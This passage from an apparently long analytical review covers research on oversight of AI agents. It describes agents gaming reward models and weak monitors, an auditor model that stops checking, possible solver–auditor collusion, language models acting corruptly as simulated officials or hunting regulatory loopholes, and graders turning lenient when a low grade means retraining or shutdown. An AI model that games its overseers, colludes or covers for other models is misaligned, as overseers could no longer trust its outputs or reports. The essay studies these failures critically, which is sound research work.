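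This differs from economists' usual reasons for preferring frequent checks, such as people paying more attention to the chance of punishment than to its size. The result might change with larger batches, or with a method that limits the influence of extreme scores by dividing all scores by their spread.

Frequent audits also supplied more gold reward, which would improve training even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, gold reward alone raised the judges' preference by 1.4 points, and adding fines increased the gain to 4.3 points. Most of the benefit at that rate therefore seems to come from deterrence. Wang and colleagues did not test gold reward alone at 20%, where it may have contributed more.

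### Random and targeted audits

Wang and colleagues targeted audits at the answers that looked most suspicious, those the Qwen reward model scored above the Llama reward model by more than a fixed threshold. The judges preferred the resulting agent 73.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% under random audits at a 5% rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

The targeted policy also used more audits. Wang and colleagues had set the threshold to select 5% of answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as the agent changed, and the share of answers audited rose to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, random auditing raised the judges' preference by 0.28 percentage points and targeted auditing raised it by 0.26. Random auditing also requires a more predictable number of audits.

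Agents can learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. In Gujarat, auditors' readings bunched just below the pollution limit, and Wang and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in the gap between the two reward models' scores. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of answers at each gap size, leaving out a narrow range just below the threshold, then compared the number the curve predicted for that range with the actual number.

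Under targeted audits, the range contained 3.7% more answers than the curve predicted (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, but its interval (−0.2 to 7.6) includes zero, so this is only tentative evidence that agents learned to stay below the threshold. The total number of audits rose, so agents did not avoid audits on a large scale.

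An agent does not have to know about the threshold for this to happen, because training favours answers that never receive fines.

### Two common remedies that did worse

Wang and colleagues also tried two standard remedies without audits, the first of which was a penalty for long answers. The judges preferred the resulting agent only 60.4% of the time, less often than with no remedy, and the capture index rose to 0.60. Wang and colleagues had chosen the penalty in 150-step trials, where it kept answers close to their original length of about 240 tokens (words or parts of words). By step 600, the average answer had shrunk to 152 tokens. A better-adjusted penalty might have done less harm.

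The second remedy scored each answer with both the Qwen and the Llama reward models and used the lower score, on the theory that an agent will find it harder to fool two reward models than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had proposed combining reward models. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers grew to 728 tokens and the judges preferred the agent 61.4% of the time, again worse than with no remedy. Both reward models tended to score longer answers higher, so taking the lower score did not remove the incentive to write more.

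The evidence against the second remedy is mixed. The remedy reduced the capture index from 0.41 to 0.22 and slightly raised gold reward, but the judges liked the answers less. Wang and colleagues ran it only twice, and the two results were several points apart. The evidence against the length penalty is stronger, because the penalty lowered gold reward and the judges also thought the answers were worse.

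### A small, fixed overseer

The agents and the reward models that trained them had only one to two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wang and colleagues found that formatting increased during preference training in three public series of models with seven to eight billion parameters, but they did not repeat the kinship or audit experiments at that size. Larger agents might find strategies that the small ones could not.

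The gold reward is itself a model and can be wrong. If both the proxy and the gold reward overrate an answer, the capture index counts it as a real improvement. If the gold reward undervalues something useful, the index counts it as rent. The judges help detect such errors, but they are also language models and may share some of the same preferences. In addition, every reward model in the experiment gets its labels from the gold reward, whereas a real reward model learns from human judgements, which can contain mistakes that agents can exploit.

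The reward model's weights stayed fixed during the agent's training, and it received nothing from the agent. The agent could therefore game it but could not steer it or collude with it. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go beyond exploiting an evaluation system and damage it, but the rent experiment does not test this.

Developers often retrain reward models as agents change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this cycle four times with even smaller models. In each round, a gold reward model labelled answers from the latest agent, a new reward model learned from the labels, and an agent trained on its rewards. Overoptimisation shrank with each round but did not disappear, and the gains diminished after the third.

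Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept the comparisons from every round and restarted the agent from its original state each time. When they continued from the previous round's agent instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even though its reward model had improved.

An agent in this cycle affects the next reward model, because its answers become training data for that model. But the gold model labels which answers are better, and each round of training rewards the agent only for its score under the current reward model, so training does not reinforce steering the next one.

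## Coding agents trained with a language model auditor

The reward models in the rent experiment stayed fixed while agents trained against them. When the overseer learns too, its designer must also keep it looking for faults. Agarwal and colleagues studied this with two language models, one that writes programs and one that looks for bugs in them, and a controller that changes both models' rewards during training.

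The solver and the auditor both start as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes a Python program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the problem and the program, and either writes a single test or declines. A good test passes on any correct program and fails on the solver's program if it has a bug.

Software then runs the benchmark's own tests to check whether the program is correct, and runs the auditor's test to see whether it exposes a bug. The designer values correct programs most, followed by bugs that the auditor catches. A refusal to answer has a small positive value, and a silent failure, meaning a wrong program that the auditor misses, has a large negative one. These values are fixed, and the controller adjusts only the rewards that train the two models.

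### The inspection game

Agarwal and colleagues first analyse a simplified version as an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Let a be the probability that the solver does good work, and q the probability that the auditor checks it.

Good work earns the solver G. Bad work earns B if the auditor checks it and G if nobody does. Bad work also brings an extra benefit T, the temptation, which might come from earlier training that favoured confident answers over admissions of uncertainty. The auditor earns C for catching bad work, pays c for every check, and loses a further f if the work turns out to be good. The equilibrium follows from two conditions:

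1. The solver expects G from good work and q × B + (1 − q) × G + T from bad work. These are equal when q = T / (G − B).
2. The auditor gets nothing if it doesn't check, and expects (1 − a) × C − a × f − c if it does. These are equal when a = (C − c) / (C + f).

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If the auditor always checked, the solver would do only good work, and checking would lose the auditor money. If the auditor never checked, the solver would do only bad work, and checking would become profitable again. The only combination that neither side can improve on alone is the one where the solver is indifferent between good and bad work and the auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking.

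If G is 1, B is −1 and T is 0.5, the auditor checks 0.5/2 = 25% of the work. If C is 1, c is 0.2 and f is 0.6, the solver does good work 0.8/1.6 = 50% of the time.

How often the solver does good work depends only on the auditor's rewards, and how often the auditor checks depends only on the solver's. If the designer makes the penalty harsher by lowering B to −3, the auditor checks half as often, 12.5% of the time, and the solver behaves as before. Becker's condition for deterrence still holds, but Becker's state chooses how often to check, whereas this auditor checks only when checking increases its own reward.

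| Change to the rewards | Good work | Work checked | Bad work that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Caught bad work earns −3 instead of −1 | 50% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| Catching bad work earns 2 instead of 1 | 69% | 25% | 23.1% |
| False alarms cost nothing | 80% | 25% | 15% |

In this example, the harsher penalty leaves the designer worse off because more bad work gets through unchecked. Better rewards for the auditor do help the designer.

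People don't follow the theory exactly. Agarwal and colleagues summarise three laboratory studies, including the inspection game experiments in Rauhut's *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). They write that harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but that offenders responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

Models under training may keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it. When the solver is careless, training pushes the auditor to check more. The solver then improves, training pushes the auditor to check less, and the solver becomes careless again.

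The designer's preferred outcome is good work with no checks, but this is not an equilibrium because the solver cheats when nobody checks. Because training changes a model only gradually, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a controller could keep both models near this outcome by changing the rewards before either has fully adapted.

### When rewarding inspectors backfires

In the table, doubling the reward for a catch reduces bad work. The economist Luciano Andreozzi showed in 2004 that it can increase bad work if the inspector commits first to how often it will check.

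This can happen in the example if the auditor also loses 0.3 whenever the solver does bad work, even when the auditor doesn't catch it. The solver does good work if the auditor checks slightly more than 25% of the time, and bad work if the auditor checks slightly less.

| Reward for a catch | Auditor's payoff just above 25% | Auditor's payoff just below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.225 |
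| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

When the auditor checks just over 25% of the work, it finds only good work, and its checks reduce its reward by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Just below that rate, it loses 0.3 but is rewarded for catching a quarter of the bad work. With a reward of 0.5 per catch, the auditor does better by deterring the solver from doing any bad work. Raising the reward to 1 makes it better for the auditor to let the bad work continue, so all of the solver's work becomes bad.

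In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) finds that a forward-looking inspector who faces short-sighted offenders does as well as one who can commit in advance. An auditor trained to maximize reward over many rounds might therefore learn to leave the solver careless enough that the auditor can keep catching it. Agarwal and colleagues reward their auditor for each test separately, so their training gives it no incentive to do this.

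### A controller that tries out reward tables

The controller sets incentives by choosing either a default reward table or one of seven variations. For example, one variation rewards the solver more for declining, another rewards the auditor more for catching bugs, and another penalises silent failures more heavily.

In each of 80 rounds, the controller picks a table, and the solver trains under it for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed. The auditor then trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed. Finally, the controller measures how much the designer values the results on problems outside the training set.

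It picks tables by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using ones that have worked. For each table, the controller keeps an average of past results, m, and a count of how often it has used the table, N. Both give less weight to older rounds, because a table that worked on a weak solver may not work on a stronger one. The controller then draws a random score for each table from a normal distribution with mean m and variance

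σ² / (N + 1)

and uses the table with the highest score. A table it has rarely used has a wide distribution, so it sometimes wins even if its average is low. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows and the better tables should win more often.

Like the tax planners, the controller has to wait for the models to adapt. Agarwal and colleagues kept the total amount of training about the same and changed how often the controller switched tables. The results got worse when it switched twice as often and improved when it switched half as often.

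### Fewer wrong programs and more refusals

Agarwal and colleagues compared the controller with three alternatives. In two of them, the same pair of models trained under a fixed reward table. One used the default table, and the other used a simple table in which every reward is 0 or 1. In the third, the solver trained alone for the same total number of steps. They tested each on 200 held-out problems, with eight answers per problem.

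Before training, 61.9% of the solver's answers were wrong programs. This share fell to 28.6% under the controller, but ended at 60.8% with the 0-or-1 table, 59.8% with the default table and 62.2% when the solver was trained alone.

The solver achieved this partly by declining to answer more often. But a solver can avoid errors this way without being useful. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and rewarded it 0.1 for each refusal, it declined 97.5% of the time and gave a wrong program only 1.0% of the time, but it solved only 1.5% of the problems.

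The refusals under the controller were more selective. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to answer every problem, 86% of its answers were wrong on the problems it would otherwise have declined, compared with 58% on all problems. The solver had evidently learned something about which problems it could not solve.

The results were weaker on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming contest problems. The solver trained under the controller gave wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with the 0-or-1 table and 85.25% for the original model. The programs it did write were also the most likely to be correct. But it declined so many problems that it solved fewer overall than the solver trained with the 0-or-1 table. It also did worse than the original model by the designer's measure of value.

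Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration on unfamiliar problems, because the controller had balanced answering against declining on a different set of problems. When they forced the solver to answer everything on LiveCodeBench, it failed 99% of the problems it had previously declined, so declining had rarely prevented a correct program.

Each method had only one training run, so the paper's error bars cover variation between problems but not between runs with different random starting points. A drop from 62% to 29% is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but it is harder to say how often another run would reproduce it.

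### How much the controller learned

Judging by its records, the controller does not seem to have learned which rewards worked best. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, about as often as if it had picked at random. At the end, its estimates for the tables ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The random scores it drew around those estimates had standard deviations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so chance decided nearly every choice.

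The improvement may therefore come from the mixture of tables. Under the default table, the solver earns 0.1 for declining and 0.1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses, so it loses nothing by guessing if the auditor is silent. Averaged over the tables the controller used, declining earned about 0.17 and an uncaught wrong program about 0.02. With those averages and a silent auditor, the solver should decline if its chance of being right is below about 15%.

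A single fixed table with those averages or random switching might have worked as well, but Agarwal and colleagues tested neither. They argue that the default table is a strong comparison because it ranked third of eight in the controller's final estimates. But those estimates came from models that had trained under all eight tables, so they are weak evidence of how models would do under the default alone.

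The other fixed table, the 0-or-1 table, is a weak comparison for a different reason. The auditor kept writing tests throughout that run, but the solver got no reward for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it.

A commenter on *alignment as equilibrium design* (Hazan, 2026), a LessWrong post by one of Agarwal's co-authors, proposed a more direct test of the theory. Researchers could take a pair of models that performs well, hold the rewards constant and continue training. If performance then fell, and the controller could prevent the fall by changing the rewards, this would show that those changes keep the models in a state they would otherwise leave.

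### An auditor that stops looking

When Agarwal and colleagues examined the run with the default table after round 46, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time. They explain this with the inspection game, arguing that the auditor had less to gain by checking as the solver improved.

The default rewards do allow this. The auditor earns 1 for catching a bug and loses 1 for a test that wrongly fails a correct program. A test that misses a bug costs it 0.15. If it declines, it earns 0.05 when the program is correct and nothing when the program is wrong. Suppose its tests wrongly fail 20% of correct programs:

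| Bugs its tests catch | Programs that are wrong | Average reward for testing | Average reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 20% | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The first two rows fit Agarwal and colleagues' explanation. Testing increases the auditor's reward on average while most programs are wrong, but not once most are right. However, about 60% of this solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of training, so the auditor still had bugs to find. The last row may be closer to what happened. An auditor that writes poor tests loses reward on average by testing even when most programs are wrong, and the default table also subtracts 2 for any output that isn't a valid test. The auditor could have learned to avoid these losses by staying silent, even if the solver had not improved.

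The two explanations differ in whether the solver captured the auditor. If the auditor learned to stop checking because the solver's work was good, then the solver's behaviour changed what the auditor learned, and the solver's remaining mistakes went unexamined. This resembles steering, although the solver had no incentive to make the auditor stop checking, because its training counted only the reward for the current program. If the auditor stopped because the default table gave testing a lower expected reward than not testing, the designers were at fault.

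Either way, a designer who counted the auditor's complaints would have seen them disappear and might have concluded that the programs were now correct. Agarwal and colleagues could tell that they were not because they ran the benchmark's tests on every program.

Those tests were also used to train the solver. It earned 1 for a correct program and at most 0.35 for an uncaught wrong one, whatever the auditor did. In the inspection game, by contrast, unchecked bad work earns as much as good work, plus the temptation. The experiment therefore gave the solver a reason to write correct programs, one it would lack if the auditor were the designer's only source of information. The commenter on Hazan's post similarly objected that many alignment methods work well when there is a reliable way to check answers.

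For work without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose random review. A more expensive judge, such as a human, examines everything the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither model is told in advance which answers the judge will see. If the judge finds a wrong answer that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so staying silent is no longer safe for the auditor. The proposal resembles the backchecks in Gujarat, but Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it in an experiment.

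Reviewing a small share of answers would inform the designer but might not deter the solver. If the auditor never flags anything and a perfectly accurate judge reviews 5% of answers, then under Becker's condition the solver's two rewards must differ by 10 to offset a temptation of 0.5. Rewards of 1 and −1 differ by only 2.

### Collusion and steering

Agarwal and colleagues name collusion as a risk but did not test for it, and Hazan argues for the equilibrium "assuming no-collusion". Tirole's condition gives some idea of which reward tables would allow a deal. Under the default table, the auditor's silence about a bug raises the solver's reward by 1.1, from −1 to 0.1, while the auditor forgoes 1. A deal could benefit both only if more than about 91% of what the solver handed over reached the auditor.

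A deal is easier under the table with the largest penalty on the solver for caught bugs. The stake rises to 1.6 and the auditor still gives up only 1, so only 63% of a side transfer has to reach the auditor for a deal to work. Under the table with a penalty for silent failures, the stake is 0.45 and the auditor loses 1.35 by staying silent, so no deal is possible even if side transfers lose nothing.

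In the experiment, the solver had almost nothing to offer the auditor. It could raise the auditor's reward only by writing programs with easily caught bugs, and it would have lost more than it gained by doing so. It could still influence the auditor through the program itself, for instance with variable names or comments that made faulty code look routine. Training would reinforce this whenever it led the auditor to decline, even without a deal between the two. Agarwal and colleagues did not look for this kind of influence.

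The controller is another possible target, since it learns from how the models perform. Like the strategic follower in Yu and Chen's example, a solver that planned across rounds could be careless under strict tables to make them appear to work badly. Suppose the controller had two tables, one of them strict, with equal estimates, and the random score for each had a standard deviation of 0.35. The controller would use each table half the time. If the solver's carelessness lowered the strict table's estimate by 0.5, the controller would use that table only about 16% of the time.

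As in the AI Economist, the agent's training horizon is too short to reinforce this. The pretence would also require the solver to write worse programs, because the controller measures its value with real tests.

Without those tests, the auditor could mislead the controller by no longer flagging wrong programs. Suppose 400 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the auditor flags 100 of them. If the controller treats every unflagged program as correct, it counts 100 wrong programs. If the auditor stops flagging, the controller counts none and rates the current rewards as excellent.

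Agarwal and colleagues remedy this by counting each randomly reviewed answer as the number of answers it represents. If the judge reviews 5% of the 900 unflagged programs, it should find about 15 wrong ones. Each counts as 20, which adds 300 and brings the controller's total to the correct 400. The estimate is imprecise because the judge could easily find 11 or 19 wrong programs instead of 15, which would make the total 320 or 480.

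### Dividing a weak monitor's reward among a team

Agarwal and colleagues' auditor started with the same abilities as the solver. In another run, they paired the solver with an auditor less than half its size, and the designer's value was still positive, at 0.17. However, they had the benchmark's tests as a backup. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 student project at Stanford University, Park trained a team of agents using only a weaker model's scores.

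Three agents, each built on the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, discuss a programming problem in a chat and submit one program. Their instructions describe the chat as private, but a monitor with three billion parameters reads the whole conversation and the program, then gives a score from 0 to 1 without access to the tests. Park ran the tests separately to measure how far the monitor's average score exceeded the share of programs that passed, and called this difference the over-reward gap.

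The monitor scored programs leniently. Across 1,000 held-out evaluations, it gave failing programs an average score of 0.61 and passing ones 0.73. In 40.5% of all evaluations, it gave a failing program a score of at least 0.5, while in 1.3% it gave a passing program a score below 0.5. Its written reasons included praise for the team's discussion and clear understanding, even when the program failed every test.

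Park kept this monitor fixed and changed only how its score became a reward for each agent:

- **Shared reward:** every agent receives the team's full score.
- **Marginal credit:** an agent receives the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent had contributed something else. To estimate this, the program draws a new contribution from the agent, keeps the others' contributions and asks the monitor to score the result.
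- **Individual grades:** the monitor grades each agent's contribution directly.

If the monitor scores a conversation at 0.8, and at 0.75 after one agent's contribution is changed, that agent's marginal credit is 0.05. An agent gets almost no credit for a polite summary that could be swapped for any other polite summary, even if it helped raise the team's score. With individual grades, by contrast, all three agents can earn high marks by writing the same kind of agreeable message.

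| Reward rule | Programs that pass | Monitor's average score | Over-reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Marginal credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |

These are averages over five training runs per rule, with standard errors for the gap. The teams with marginal credit earned the lowest monitor scores of the three groups but wrote the most working programs. A designer who chose the rule with the highest monitor score would have picked the shared reward.

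Park concludes that grades that agents can copy make gaming worse. The results support this only when individual grades are compared with marginal credit. Individual grades produced the same average gap as the shared reward, and the gap for an agent working alone is too uncertain to show that either was worse than having no team. However, individual grades produced the most consistent gap from run to run.

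The evidence that marginal credit helps is stronger, but marginal credits are usually small, so they might just train the agents less, leaving them less practised at pleasing the monitor. The share of correct programs on the training problems rose by 13 percentage points with marginal credit, nearly as much as the 15 points with a shared reward, which counts against this explanation. Comparing how far each rule moved the agents from their starting behaviour would help to test it further.

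Park also looked for simple explanations of the gap. Replacing one trained agent with the original model hardly changed the monitor's score for the teams, so the score did not depend on any single agent. A simple text classifier that saw only the conversation correctly identified whether an episode was in the half with the larger gap 67% to 74% of the time. This shows only that the monitor scores certain kinds of writing too highly, though Park calls the classifier a collusion probe. The monitor is fixed, like the reward models in the rent experiment, so the agents can game it but cannot make a deal with it.

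The project used one pair of models, with 200 short Python exercises for training and 50 held-out ones. Marginal credit needs an extra score from the monitor for every agent in every episode, which made those runs the slowest to train. It also doesn't correct the monitor's judgement. If one agent alone finds a phrase that adds 0.3 to the score of a broken program, marginal credit gives that agent the full 0.3.

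## Corruption and leniency among language model officials

Agarwal and colleagues' solver had almost nothing to offer its auditor, but government officials can trade contracts, money and favours. A simulated government therefore gives language models more opportunities to collude. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had models play the institutions of whole governments and measured how often corruption appeared in the transcripts.

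### Three simulated governments

The simulations run in Concordia, a framework for placing language models in a shared social setting. Each agent plays an institution, such as the Treasury or Parliament, with its own aims, powers and limits. At each step, it reads about the state of the country and recent events, then writes what it does. A program called the game master passes on messages, decides what happens as a result and updates the shared state. It has no instruction to introduce corruption, and it stops one agent from dictating another's actions.

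S P and Kumaraguru used three templates, which they named after political systems but did not intend to represent real countries. The "communist" template has 21 institutions under a concentrated executive that plans the economy. The "socialist" one has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and labour organisations with a formal say in policy. The "US federal" one has 28, with separate branches of government, independent regulators and an audit office. Six language models completed 180 runs between them, usually ten for each model and template.

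A separate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored the transcripts in short segments, about 156 per run. It looked for 14 kinds of misconduct and rated each segment from 0 to 5 for abuse of power (30% of the total), private benefit (25%), concealment (25%) and harm to institutions (20%). A segment counted as a failure if Gemini detected corruption, gave a weighted total of at least 3 out of 5 and reported a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

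A single such segment made the whole run a "governance failure". "Severe core corruption" required a total of at least 3.5 and one of eight kinds of misconduct, such as bribery, theft or bid-rigging. The table shows the share of runs with any governance failure, then the share with severe core corruption.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% / 50% | 30% / 10% | 75% / 17% |
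| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% / 10% | 10% / 0% | 80% / 40% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 100% / 60% | 70% / 30% | 90% / 50% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100% / 70% | 100% / 80% | 90% / 70% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% / 80% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails in nearly every run. The results support this conclusion for GPT-5-mini and Claude, whose combined failure rate ranges from 20% to 78% across templates, while the two models average 43% and 64%. Across all six models, however, average failure rates vary less by template (68% to 89%) than by model (43% to 100%). With about ten runs for each combination of model and template, the individual rates are very uncertain; the 95% confidence interval for Claude's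 40% runs from 12% to 74%.

They attribute the 100% rates to capability, arguing that no structure can restrain a capable enough model. Their own results make this doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of all, though it is far more capable than a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The largest Qwen model also had less severe corruption than the next largest under two of the templates.

The experiment included a charter of a few short rules, kept in the agents' memory, that forbade bribes and collusion and required agents to disclose conflicts of interest. S P and Kumaraguru write that light safeguards reduced risk in some settings but did not consistently prevent severe failures. But they give no rates with and without the charter, and they list that comparison as not run, so the charter's effect is unknown.

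### Corruption or a story about corruption

The paper illustrates misconduct with single lines instead of full episodes. In its bribery example, black-market fuel syndicates bribe junior transport officers and divert shipments. The agents play whole institutions, so none of them plays a syndicate or a junior officer. The line could come from a transport ministry reporting a crime or from the game master narrating one, and in either case no model took a bribe. The bid-rigging example, in which industry participants communicate more and seem to coordinate, reads like a regulator's suspicion. If the scoring model flags such lines, a run in which the government uncovers a bribery ring counts as a failure of that government.

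Even when an agent does act corruptly, it may be continuing a political drama as human writers would, since novels, news reports and histories contain many corrupt officials. S P and Kumaraguru tested part of this explanation by removing the words "communist", "socialist" and "US federal" from GPT-5-mini's prompts. The failures continued, and they also occurred in a simulated stock market. However, names such as Politburo and Gosplan (the Soviet planning agency) would have given the same hint if they stayed in the prompts. The paper's appendix also mentions random "agent alignment draws" without explaining them. If these draws assigned some agents a dishonest character, those agents were following instructions when they acted corruptly.

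The simulations also lack a stake in Tirole's sense, because a ministry that takes a bribe in the story gains nothing that affects the model's training. Researchers could test whether payments influence decisions by blocking transfers between institutions and checking whether officials still favour the same parties. The software has a switch for this, but the paper also lists that comparison as not run.

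A corrupt model with real authority over contracts does the same damage even if it is only role-playing. But a corruption rate measured in a political drama is weak evidence of how a model that approves invoices all day would behave, because the two prompts suggest different behaviour.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that agents copy what they see around them. Chen put agents into small societies with arbitrary group labels, had them play ten rounds of a point-sharing game, and then tested each agent on a single decision. When Chen scripted the earlier rounds so that everyone shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the agent's own group appeared to favour the other group, the agent did too. This held for all fifteen OpenAI models in the study. Agents in the simulated governments also read a history of recent events, so one corrupt act early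 in a run might lead to others.

### How far to trust the scoring model

S P and Kumaraguru had at least three people label each of 200 random segments. The labellers agreed with one another on 82% of judgements. Judged by the majority label, 82% of the segments that the scoring model flagged as corrupt were corrupt, and the model flagged 74% of all the corrupt segments. Because the model missed more corrupt segments than it wrongly flagged, S P and Kumaraguru call their corruption rates mildly conservative.

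That is reasonable for the share of segments, but not necessarily for the share of runs, because one false alarm among 156 segments marks a run as a failure. If the scoring model wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, 79% of entirely clean runs would count as failures. The severity and confidence thresholds should remove some false alarms. Nine of Claude's ten runs under the socialist template also contained no flagged segment, which suggests a much lower error rate, at least for that kind of text. Longer transcripts still have more chances to fail, and the templates differ in how many institutions they include.

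The people who checked the labels used the same definition of corruption as the scoring model. If both counted a report of bribery as corruption, their agreement would not reveal that mistake.

The rates might also change with another scoring model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive versions of language model judges on four datasets. Newer or larger judges were not reliably better, and asking the same judge repeatedly helped little when its errors were correlated. Scoring the 180 transcripts again with another company's model would be an easy check.

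The scoring model's categories include regulatory capture, but S P and Kumaraguru leave it out of core corruption and give no separate rate for it. The simulations therefore do not measure how often the institutions captured their regulators.

### Training that finds gaps in written rules

The simulated officials could influence other officials but got no reward for doing so. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for doing well under a written regulation, but no official had discretion over how to apply it. Their test, SocioHack, has 72 environments: 32 use real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes, and 20 move those invented regulations to fictional worlds.

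Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The model reads the regulation, its own role and the scoring rules, and writes several plans. Nothing tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects from fixed rules and calculates a score.
3. Training reinforces the plans that score best. A plan that breaks an existing patch earns nothing.
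4. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the program adds a patch, a new clause meant to close it, to the next round's instructions.

In an environment based on American drug-patent law, the first loophole the model found let drug makers delay a competitor by using several 30-month stays. Congress closed that loophole in 2003.

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged but produce the same number of plans. One has the model write all the plans in a single pass, another prompts the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches, and the third combines and mutates earlier plans. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found.

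| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Single pass | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and mutating plans | 53% | 52% | 59% |

Training did best on real regulations, where 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods. But the untrained model already found most of what the trained one did. The real loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may have already read about many of them. On the planted loopholes, training did no better than the best alternative, and in the fictional worlds it did worse than two of the other methods.

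At its best checkpoint, a model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the environments containing them. This suggests that training taught more than recall, although choosing the best checkpoint somewhat inflates the result.

These strategies are gaming because they exploit what a rule permits. A firm might instead influence whoever applies the rule, by lobbying the regulator or offering an inspector a job, but here the simulator's weights and rules stayed fixed. The agent's plans did lead to new patches, but these made the rules less favourable to it. A far-sighted agent might hide a good loophole to keep it open, but Liu and colleagues reward each plan separately, so their training doesn't reinforce hiding loopholes.

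The model could also have gamed the simulator instead of the regulation, by writing plans that the simulator overrates. Liu and colleagues tested this by having the model predict which of two plans would score higher, and its predictions were unreliable. This is weak evidence against such gaming, because training can teach a model to write what a scorer overrates without teaching it to predict scores. Human checkers accepted about 90% of the simulator's translations from plans into actions, which offers some further reassurance.

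None of the defences that Liu and colleagues tested stopped the search:

- Multiplying all penalties by 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. Becker's theory suggests why, since a larger fine does not deter conduct that the rule permits.
- Changes to the training method lowered the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% at best, in a test on only three environments.
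- Models often refused when asked directly for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score.
- When asked to review its own strategies, the trained model recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

In five environments that Liu and colleagues ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, the model kept finding loopholes despite repeated patching. This was partly because many patches banned the wording of a strategy but left its mechanism available.

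### Graders who know what a bad grade will do

An overseer with discretion might be lenient without receiving anything in return, if it considers how its verdict will affect the agent. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether language models grade other models more leniently when the grade has consequences for the graded model. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from safe answers to openly harmful ones, and had three open models judge each as safe or unsafe.

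Each grader judged every response under four conditions. The first mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a short notice that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users. Gupta and colleagues could therefore compare verdicts on identical text.

The largest fall in unsafe verdicts came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which judged subtly harmful responses from one benchmark. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when there were no consequences and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment, a drop of about 15 responses out of 150.

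The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues divide the results for two safety benchmarks into 72 comparisons and report that 58 became more lenient or did not change. Their detailed results show only 56, of which 46 became more lenient and 10 did not change. The other 16 became stricter. Gupta and colleagues also report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the grader and the notice, but the detailed results give only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Most of the fall comes from one benchmark.

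Gupta and colleagues had expected the deployment notice to make graders stricter, because a harmful model would reach more people. They call the leniency they found a paradox. But a grader that wanted to help the graded model would be lenient under all three notices, because a high score always benefits that model.

The experiment cannot show that graders had any such aim. No condition used a notice of similar length that left out the consequences, so the extra text or the mention of a safety audit might have changed the verdicts by itself. Results on a third benchmark, of ordinary questions, are also evidence against a simple wish to protect other models. The notices made two of the graders more lenient towards flawed answers but stricter towards needless refusals, which DeepSeek-V3 rated unsafe up to 11 points more often.

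Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning will not expose this bias. However, their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so finding none may mean that the search did not work properly.

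### Why a grader might be lenient

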